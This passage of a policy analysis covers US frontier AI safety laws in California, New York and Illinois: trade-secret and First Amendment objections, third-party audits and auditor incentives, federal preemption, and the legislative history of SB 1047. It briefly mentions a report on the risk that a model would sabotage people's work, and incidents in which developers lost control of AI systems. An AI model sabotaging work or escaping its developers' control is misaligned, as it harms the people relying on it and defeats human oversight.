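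The objection that disclosure exposes trade secrets is much weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact them. Companies must keep the unredacted text for five years, but nobody outside the company routinely reads it, so a developer could redact an embarrassing test result as a trade secret with little chance of being caught.

Publication could also help attackers. Knowing how a company guards its weights could help a thief steal them, and someone planning an attack could learn which model would be most useful for it. A developer can describe its security practices in general terms and redact sensitive details, such as which employees have access or how its network works. Test results are harder to publish safely, because criminals as well as officials would learn from a report that a model helps with one stage of making a weapon. If the model is already on sale, though, criminals can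 find out much of this by trying it.

Companies have better reason to worry about the confidential files. State offices will receive regular summaries of the risks from internal models, some of them unreleased, and these would interest foreign intelligence services. SB 53 restricts the summaries to staff who specifically need them, but officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Tightening the clause on incident reports would meet the objection without reducing what developers have to report.

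### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can invoke it too. A company that wins on this ground can get a disclosure requirement struck down altogether. The result depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

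- Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say, the law has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test comes from a 1980 case about an electricity company's advertising and applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
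- The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer whose advertisement did not tell clients that they might owe costs if they lost. It allows compelled statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

Companies therefore try to show that a disclosure is not commercial speech, or that it is controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Musk's social media company X challenged a California law that made platforms report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The lower court had applied *Zauderer* and upheld the law. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports because they made companies take positions on fiercely disputed subjects. The court suggested that a state could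 still require a platform to publish its existing policies. California settled the case in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce those reporting requirements.

In xAI's case, Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because people can use the summaries to compare models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the easier *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. California won this first ruling, but Bernal warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

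xAI appealed, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in the brief that Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief on the other side, which argued for a relaxed test whenever a law makes companies give accurate information about a product. Lawyers told Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a ruling could affect transparency laws well beyond AB 2013. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes.

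A climate disclosure ruling from earlier that month may be more relevant to SB 53. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to publish emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). It also blocked a separate law on climate-related financial risk, which the court thought made companies give predictive and subjective judgements about their future. The vote was 2–1, and the dissenting judge wanted to block the emissions rules as well, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

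By that reasoning, the basic facts about a model that SB 53 requires look fairly safe. A summary of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable because it concerns events that have not happened and depends partly on what customers do with the model. California could answer that the act requires only the results of assessments the company has made of its own product under its own framework, and that buyers have an interest in knowing whether a product is dangerous. That answer is decent for the model reports but less convincing for the framework, which the law requires a company to write whether or not it already had one.

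Requiring companies to send reports to officials instead of publishing them might not stop courts from blocking a law. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that made online businesses assess the risks their products posed to children, although companies had to give those reports only to the state Attorney General, on request. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. A law could, for example, require companies to report which tests were run, who ran them and the scores. But a regulator also needs to know how the company interprets the scores, and a court is most likely to strike down the requirement to disclose that interpretation.

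### What auditors check

Illinois requires outside audits as well as disclosure. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's act and assess its internal controls. This requirement applies from the start of 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Unlike the public, the auditor can compare what the company published with what it did.

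The law includes rules on the auditor's access to information and on keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The developer publishes a summary of the report and gives regulators a redacted version, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. If that is right, officials may never read the full report unless they seek it out.

Other proposals have arranged audits differently.

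| Scheme | How an auditor qualifies | What the auditor judges | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047, June 2024 version | A state office accredits it | Compliance with the bill | From 2028, no release without a certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 | It must be independent | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | The developer publishes a summary |
| California SB 813, 2025 text | The Attorney General designates a private body | Whether a developer meets that body's standards | A voluntary certificate helps the developer defend lawsuits |
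| California AB 1405, 2025 text | It enrols with a state agency | Nothing new; the bill regulates auditors | The public can report an auditor's misconduct |
| FRONTIER Act, verification organisations | The Under Secretary licenses it | Whether the safety plan and safeguards are good enough | A report at least every six months |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | It certifies itself | Catastrophic risk from the company's models and practices | A judge owes its findings no deference |

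The most common technical objection is that there are no agreed standards for judging whether a frontier model is safe. This matters a great deal for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers and Anthropic's evaluators, who have to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. It matters much less in Illinois, where auditors check whether a company followed its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, an auditor can look for the test records without judging how good the test was. The company could therefore pass the audit even if its framework was inadequate.

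The European Union has already faced a version of this problem. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. Under the EU rules, platforms tell their auditors which benchmarks they used to judge their own compliance. That is a sensible start when standards are missing, but an auditor who simply accepts those benchmarks is only checking whether the company meets its own interpretation of the rules.

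### Too few auditors, leaks and cost

Most of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them. Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to train auditors, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That may be enough time for compliance audits, since accounting firms have long checked records and controls and can hire technical help, but judging the safeguards themselves takes rarer skills. The shortage of people with those skills is the strongest argument for Carson's complaint that the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws before its verifiers existed.

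Auditors could also leak what they learn, by accident or by taking a job with a competitor. The risk depends on what they need to see, and very little auditing requires a copy of the model's weights. Auditors can check that a company ran a test by reading records and interviewing staff in the company's offices. If they test a model themselves, they need to use it, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, but the company can keep the weights on its own machines.

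Cost is harder to assess, because the first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. Financial auditing gives a rough idea. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that companies subject to full audits of their financial controls spent an average of about $2.3 million a year on compliance. That is roughly 0.5 per cent of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold and about 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. For a company at the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold, it would be nearly 5 per cent of revenue if the company earned the whole sum in one year. But the Act covers only companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the audit would add less than 1 per cent to such a company's yearly spending.

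An AI audit may cost several times as much, since the work is new and the experts are expensive. Even ten times the price would not seriously burden the largest developers. But a high price could still discourage compliance in Illinois, where the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If an audit costs $2.3 million, a company that cared only about money would save by skipping the first one and paying the fine.

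Voluntary reviews show that an outsider can do useful work inside a frontier developer. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work, together with a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. However, the model had already been on sale for five months, and Anthropic had invited the review, which a developer that expects unfavourable findings may be less willing to do.

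### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Supporters of audits fear that companies will pick the auditor least likely to find anything. Bullock criticized Anthropic's draft on these grounds, which would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Hashim quotes him as saying that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

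Suppose a developer pays its auditor $3 million a year and would drop it for giving a bad report. If the auditor otherwise expects to keep the client for five years, being strict could cost it $15 million. Being lenient might cost it a licence worth $50 million, but only if officials find out, so leniency is more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent. An auditor that has certified itself has no government licence to lose and risks only its reputation. There are also so few frontier developers that losing one client could ruin a specialist firm.

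The best evidence on outside audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). When each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as was usual, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. For another group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

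The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety plan. Still, a gap between 7 and 59 per cent is hard to dismiss, and American AI bills have mostly kept the arrangement that produced it, in which the company hires its own auditor. Licensing helps if officials are willing to revoke licences. A legislature could go further and have the state assign the auditor while the developer still pays.

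AB 1405's register would make it easier to identify auditors with a record of complaints, but it would not change who pays them. SB 813 might lead developers to shop around more for lenient certifiers, because a certificate would also help them in court. Much would then depend on how readily the Attorney General removed certifiers whose standards had become too lax.

### Why developers came to accept audits

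OpenAI backed Illinois's bill while industry trade groups opposed it, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. A few months later, Anthropic included outside evaluators in its own draft for Congress.

The simplest explanation is that companies found the required audits tolerable. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has obeyed the act and has working controls, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already been publishing frameworks for years. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the three state laws had together become a national standard in practice, so most of what the Illinois auditor checks is work that developers must do for California and New York anyway. Audits also help a careful company demonstrate its care, and they may expose careless competitors.

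Politics probably mattered as well. By October 2026, after a summer of incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems, Hashim thought that stronger state laws were imminent. Anthropic's draft combines outside evaluation with a clause displacing state laws on frontier AI, which is worth far more to a developer than an audit costs. Anthropic may also believe, as it has long argued, that outside checks make its models safer, but its draft set no licence or common standard for evaluators, and a company can welcome outside checks while still wanting a great deal of say over who does them.

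## State rules against a single national rule

A company can accept every duty in a safety law and still argue that Congress, not a state legislature, should impose those duties. If Congress copied New York's law into federal law and overrode the original, developers would still have to publish safety plans and report incidents. Overriding the law without replacing it would have the same effect on developers as a repeal.

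Some supporters of preemption want a federal standard in place first, while others want Congress to preempt state laws before the standard is ready. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In January a coalition of advocacy groups had asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed" (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). But once the state laws are gone, companies have much less reason to press for a federal law, even if the coalition sincerely wants one. Trahan told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium", and that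 she would not sign on to one (*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

### The patchwork argument

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers the same model in every state. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by the pseudonymous commentator lockestep1776, therefore argues that states can sensibly regulate how a chatbot treats a teenager in Salt Lake City, but not how a company trains the model behind it. If fifty legislatures regulate training, a developer may face fifty definitions of a frontier model and have to file fifty sets of reports. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), Stanford economist Patrick McLaughlin compares such separate state rules to the tolls on the medieval Rhine.

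The worst case is two laws that a company cannot obey at once. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, said that some online safety laws require websites to verify users' ages while limiting their right to collect or keep the information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers thought small businesses would suffer most and might leave some states.

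Duplicate reports are a milder problem, and their cost depends on whether every state accepts the same document. Suppose a quarterly risk summary takes 100 hours at $500 an hour, or $50,000. Separate summaries for three states would cost $600,000 a year, which is 0.12 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. For fifty states they would cost $10 million, or 2 per cent. If all fifty accepted the same summary, the cost would be about $200,000.

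Even if state laws don't contradict or duplicate one another, the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for everyone, because companies find it easier to follow one demanding rule everywhere than to run separate operations. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." The Civitas Institute added that if California made a mistake in regulating AI development, people in every other state would lose the innovations it prevented. This is a serious complaint about democracy, since Texans cannot vote out a Californian legislator, but it is not really a complaint about a patchwork of laws, because companies would be following the same rule nationwide.

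### The dormant commerce clause

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter, a principle called the dormant commerce clause. Courts nearly always strike down a state law that favours local companies over out-of-state ones. Otherwise, under a 1970 Supreme Court decision, they strike down a law only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

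In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz argued that AI proposals in California and New York risked violating the Constitution because they imposed costs far outside the state that greatly outweighed their local benefits. In their view, a state could still punish harmful uses of AI within its borders.

The best precedent for opponents of state AI laws is probably a 1959 Supreme Court decision that struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on lorries, when Arkansas required straight ones. A 2023 decision helps them much less. The court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of California's pork comes from other states. It refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told a House subcommittee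 that people had misread recent rulings as giving states more freedom than they have. He has a point, because the justices disagreed about when courts should weigh a law's burdens on interstate trade against its local benefits, and the pork decision did not abolish that test.

Applying the test to a frontier law requires estimating how much the law reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. The burden is easier to estimate. When Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in September 2025, New York's bill still forbade the release of some models, which could have delayed a product nationwide. The laws now in force or about to take effect mostly require documents and reports, and they apply equally to in-state and out-of-state developers. A court would find it hard to call that burden clearly excessive.

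### How far California, New York and Illinois conflict

The three frontier laws share "nearly identical definitions, requirements, and enforcement mechanisms", according to MultiState. In the free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compared the three laws and likewise described them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He called mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

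The differences that remain mostly concern how much a developer must do.

| Subject | How the laws differ | How a developer can comply with all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Report to both within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Only Illinois requires them | Hire an auditor for Illinois |
| Whistleblowers | California and Illinois protect them, with stronger rules in Illinois; New York's law has no such section | Run the Illinois reporting channel everywhere |
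| New reporting duties | A New York office can add them | Watch for new rules in New York |

None of these resembles the mudguard example. lockestep1776 complained that New York's deadline makes California's a "dead letter", which is roughly true for an incident that both laws cover. But a company that reports within three days meets both deadlines.

The states have also planned for a national rule. All three let developers meet some duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. An easier fix for duplicate filings might not need Congress. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already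 use. Developers would save work only if those states agreed to accept the shared report in place of a separate filing.

People who warn of a patchwork usually quote much larger numbers. State legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Most bills fail, and many that pass set up a committee or outlaw a particular kind of fake image. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) studied enacted laws for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, which drew on that study, reports that only 33 of the 276 AI laws passed between 2023 and 2025 (12 per cent) regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Only a few of those 33 are about frontier safety.

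The argument is stronger as a forecast. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), a January newsletter essay, agreed that most earlier bills were harmless but found many substantive ones in the new sessions, with several competing approaches to each topic. It said that states sometimes converge on a common law, sometimes follow the strictest of a few models, and sometimes produce a true patchwork. Frontier laws have so far converged, partly because legislators copied one another, but that could change. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reported that on 18 November California published recommendations for new safety and security standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers. If California adopted its own security standard and New York a different one, a developer might for the first time have to choose between them.

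### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws comes from Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted.

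Wagener's estimate starts from the $1.3 trillion he expected the government to spend on professional services over the decade. He assumed that AI makes workers who use it 15 per cent more productive and that preemption would increase its use by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3 per cent saving, or $39 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise US output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That is about $659 billion that year, of which the government would collect 17.3 per cent, or $114 billion. He did the same for each earlier year and added up the results.

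But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener credited the whole gain from AI to preemption, in effect assuming that state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. This contradicts the first part of his estimate, in which preemption increases the use of AI by only a fifth. If use with preemption is 120 and use without it is 100, preemption accounts for 20/120 of the gain, or one sixth. Applying that share to the tax figure reduces it from $561 billion to about $94 billion, and the total to about $133 billion.

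Even that total depends on the 20 per cent, for which Wagener gave no evidence. He didn't measure what any enacted state law costs a company, or subtract the value of preventing any harm. Six months earlier, his CCIA paper *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The tax part of the estimate then rose from $204 billion to $561 billion because he used a different forecast of AI's benefits, not because of new information about state laws.

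The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law. A safety plan that OpenAI publishes for California has very little effect on whether an accountant in Ohio uses ChatGPT, so the estimate is almost no help in judging whether to preempt frontier laws alone.

### Preemption with no federal rule in its place

Washington has tried to displace state AI laws repeatedly since May 2025. The early attempts offered no federal duties on frontier developers in return.

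| Attempt | What it would do to state laws | Federal duties on frontier developers | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget bill, 2025 | Block most of them for ten years | None | Senate removed the clause, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Block laws aimed specifically at AI | No agreed text | Left out of the bill |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband money | None | In force, partly carried out |
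| White House framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress to preempt them | Recommendations only | Not law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Block laws on model development for three years | Safety plans, reports and audits | Became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Block new duties in three areas | Similar, with licensed verifiers | Pending in the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
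| Trahan's summary, November 2026 | Block only weaker laws | More reporting and audits | Full text not released |

House Republicans put the moratorium into the budget bill, with an exemption for criminal laws. Ted Cruz's version in the Senate dropped the exemption. The Senate allows only budgetary matters in such a bill, so Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal broadband grants after the parliamentarian raised concerns. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), the money at stake was probably the whole $42.5 billion programme, not just a new $500 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that the moratorium's broad wording also threatened laws on children's online safety, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. On 1 July 2025 nearly every senator voted to remove the moratorium from the bill.

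Hung (2026) examined the failed clause in a law journal, expected the pressure to centralise to persist, and discussed whether the Constitution allows centralisation. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state legislatures. In 2018 the Supreme Court used that rule to strike down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting. A law that only bans state AI laws looks somewhat similar. But the court has accepted a law that stops states from regulating air fares, because it gives airlines a right to set their own. Congress could probably save a moratorium by writing it as a right for developers, so the constitutional objection is mostly to how the ban is worded.

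Later in 2025, Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress might attach to the annual defence bill, according to S&P Global (2025). House Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed it as federal overreach, Reason (2025) reported, and the final bill did not include it. LawAI concluded from these fights that a new moratorium would have no realistic chance of passing without some substantive federal AI policy alongside it.

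Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this one put pressure on the states instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. The task force began in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) reports that Commerce had delivered its list, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* still described work on the list as stalled in May. The framework that followed in March was four pages long and did not by itself preempt any state law.

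The order may have discouraged some states. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law that year, down from 39 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). But the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. The states that held back were about as likely to be Democratic as Republican, and Brennen found no simple link between holding back and the amount of broadband money a state could lose.

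### Colorado

Colorado is the clearest case of a state changing its AI law while the federal government was attacking it. The state's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. It was not a frontier safety law. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations, and the legislature twice postponed its start.

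According to lockestep1776, xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the state Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. It dropped the duty of care, the risk assessments and the impact assessments, but kept the disclosure and record-keeping requirements. On 1 July, after the old act had been replaced, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrode that act.

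The dates suggest, but do not prove, that the lawsuit helped. Colorado's legislators had been trying to rewrite the act for two years, and majorities that large suggest many of them wanted a change anyway. Business groups had also campaigned against the cost. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cited a projection that the law would leave Colorado with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output, which can't be checked because the law never took effect.

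No court decided whether Colorado had the right to pass the act, so the case gives California and New York little legal guidance. But it shows that a lawsuit can add to the pressure on a state even if no judge rules on the law. Colorado gave up the act's duty of care, a requirement that California and New York had already left out of their frontier laws.

### The case against preemption in both parties

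Opposition to preemption is unusually bipartisan. In June 2025, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led fellow Republican governors in a letter opposing the moratorium. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed preemption that November, and 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the leading federal draft in June 2026. These counts come from lockestep1776, who favours preemption and so had no reason to exaggerate them.

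Utah's HB 286 would have required safety and child-protection plans and protected whistleblowers. It applied only to the largest models and capped fines at $1 million. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican in the state House and a former Google executive. A committee approved the bill unanimously, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia plans to bring it back in the next session.

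He argues that states act because Congress has not, and that they are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. Thierer replied in his testimony that this does not work when one or two large states set the rule for everybody. Thierer is partly right about frontier models, because the same model is on sale in Utah and New York, so nobody can compare the two states to see which law prevented more catastrophes. But states can test whether a rule is workable. For example, Illinois will find out from 2028 whether there are enough competent auditors, before Congress has to rely on them nationally.

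States also have a constitutional claim to protect health and safety. *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* (Sanders, 2026) traces that claim through examples from household chemicals to building codes. The claim is most convincing for AI used in clinics and schools. Fiefia told the December panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, but his own bill covered catastrophic risks because no federal law did.

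Some objections that sound like arguments about federalism are actually about what the state laws require. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, put New York's RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst state AI policies. Its article *AI Policy Contagion* objected that states were copying bad rules from one another, including the frontier rules that New York took from California. Copying makes state laws more alike, so someone worried only about a patchwork should welcome it.

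### From a ceiling to a floor

The Great American AI Act draft was the first of these attempts to offer binding federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for preemption. Trahan said the talks with Obernolte had not started with preemption, and that she would accept it only with "the strongest possible federal standard". The draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models until December 2029, if Congress passed it in 2026. States would have kept their general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection, and could have regulated a model once it was released. Trahan wanted the expiry date to force Congress to check whether the law was working.

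That design weakens the argument that the bill is needed to replace a patchwork of state laws. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) pointed out that the draft would have left much of that patchwork intact. Most of the thousand or more bills that campaigners cite concern uses of AI, which Trahan deliberately left to the states. The draft would mainly have displaced a few state laws on frontier AI that hardly conflict.

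Two software trade groups supported the draft. Critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. The Democratic co-chairs of a House AI commission, including Lieu, said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal frontier framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced too much state law. Fiefia objected to the length of the ban, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Training computation would increase about 70-fold in that time at the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Andreessen Horowitz quoted in 2024.

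The FRONTIER Act replaced the ban on regulating "development" with a ban on new duties in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The new ban was narrower in one way, since it named three subjects, but it was also harder for a state to get around. Under the June wording, a state might have argued that a report due on the day of a model's release regulated release rather than development.

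Trahan's November rewrite would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. According to Politico, which Lau and colleagues cite, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

A federal floor would give some protection to people in the many states without a frontier law, but it would not give developers a single rule. New York could restore its ban on releasing dangerous models even after the federal law passed. That is why, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the Cato Institute's Londono (2026) responded to a Senate framework from Democrat Maria Cantwell by insisting that a federal law must be "unifying" and preemptive.

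When federal law sets only a floor, it can also be unclear which law is more protective. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours but only when someone had been hurt, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. The state law would be stricter on timing but weaker on coverage. Congress could avoid years of litigation by telling courts to compare the laws clause by clause.

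Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and otherwise rely on ordinary conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, federal law overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. This would resolve conflicts between state and federal rules, but not conflicts between two states' rules. Congress could also let one federal report satisfy every state's reporting duty, which would remove duplicate reports without weakening any state's safeguards.

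Schruers told the same panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that industry wanted a harmonised national approach. A strong federal law of the kind Butler described would do much to provide one. But the CCIA estimate from a year earlier attributed all of its $600 billion to removing state laws and did not include a federal standard.

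## How objections changed the bills in California, New York and Illinois

The state laws that Congress may override are already much weaker than the bills first proposed. Legislators in California and New York dropped outside audits, most of the large fines and a ban on releasing dangerous models. Illinois then brought back the audits, and some New York legislators now want to restore more of the dropped provisions.

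### SB 1047 in the legislature

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a group founded by students. In California, this means that they helped Wiener develop the bill and campaigned for it. In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed nine opponents, all business associations, including CalChamber, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA.

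By June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nineteen opponents. The new names included associations of fuel retailers, land title companies and firms that rent out road barriers, whose members were unlikely to train a frontier model. They probably joined CalChamber's coalition because they generally disliked new business regulation. No frontier developer appeared on either list under its own name.

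This early opposition did little to weaken the bill. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly committee then made it stricter. The committee responded to CalChamber's catch-22 complaint by removing the exemption for models that developers judged safe before training, so every developer of a covered model would have all the duties. It also changed an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models into a ban, and made outside audits compulsory from 2028. CalChamber had more success on open-weight models, because the committee narrowed the shutdown duty to exclude altered copies outside the developer's control.

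Wiener made his main concessions on 15 August. Most of them answered a complaint that somebody had made in public:

- He abolished the Frontier Model Division and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for both in July.
- He removed the perjury penalty. CalChamber had warned of criminal liability in June, and Andreessen Horowitz repeated the warning on 2 August.
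- He dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. According to Calvin, both start-ups and larger companies had criticised it.
- He exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, to reassure open-source developers.
- He let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training.

A few of the August amendments made the bill tougher. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, rather than send them only to the regulator as in the earlier text, and the state could have fined auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

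Anthropic was the critic that most clearly changed its position. It offered conditional support in July, then told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who had not opposed the bill, endorsed it on 26 August. OpenAI announced its opposition on 21 August, six days after the concessions, and argued that Congress should regulate frontier models. Lofgren, Eshoo and NetChoice remained critical after the amendments.

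Both chambers passed the final version by about three to one at the end of August. Nine senators voted against it, compared with one in May, although the bill had become milder. The concessions therefore won Wiener very little visible support, though they may have kept some legislators from withdrawing theirs.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that singling out models by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be clear and enforceable, and accepted that a California-only approach might be justified.

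Taken literally, the governor's veto message objects to the choice of companies and accepts strong enforcement. Wiener's August concessions mostly concerned enforcement, so they did not address the governor's stated objection. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), attributed the veto to a fear of stifling innovation. That explanation fits the governor's later signing of SB 53 better than his complaint about size does, because SB 53 kept the computing threshold.

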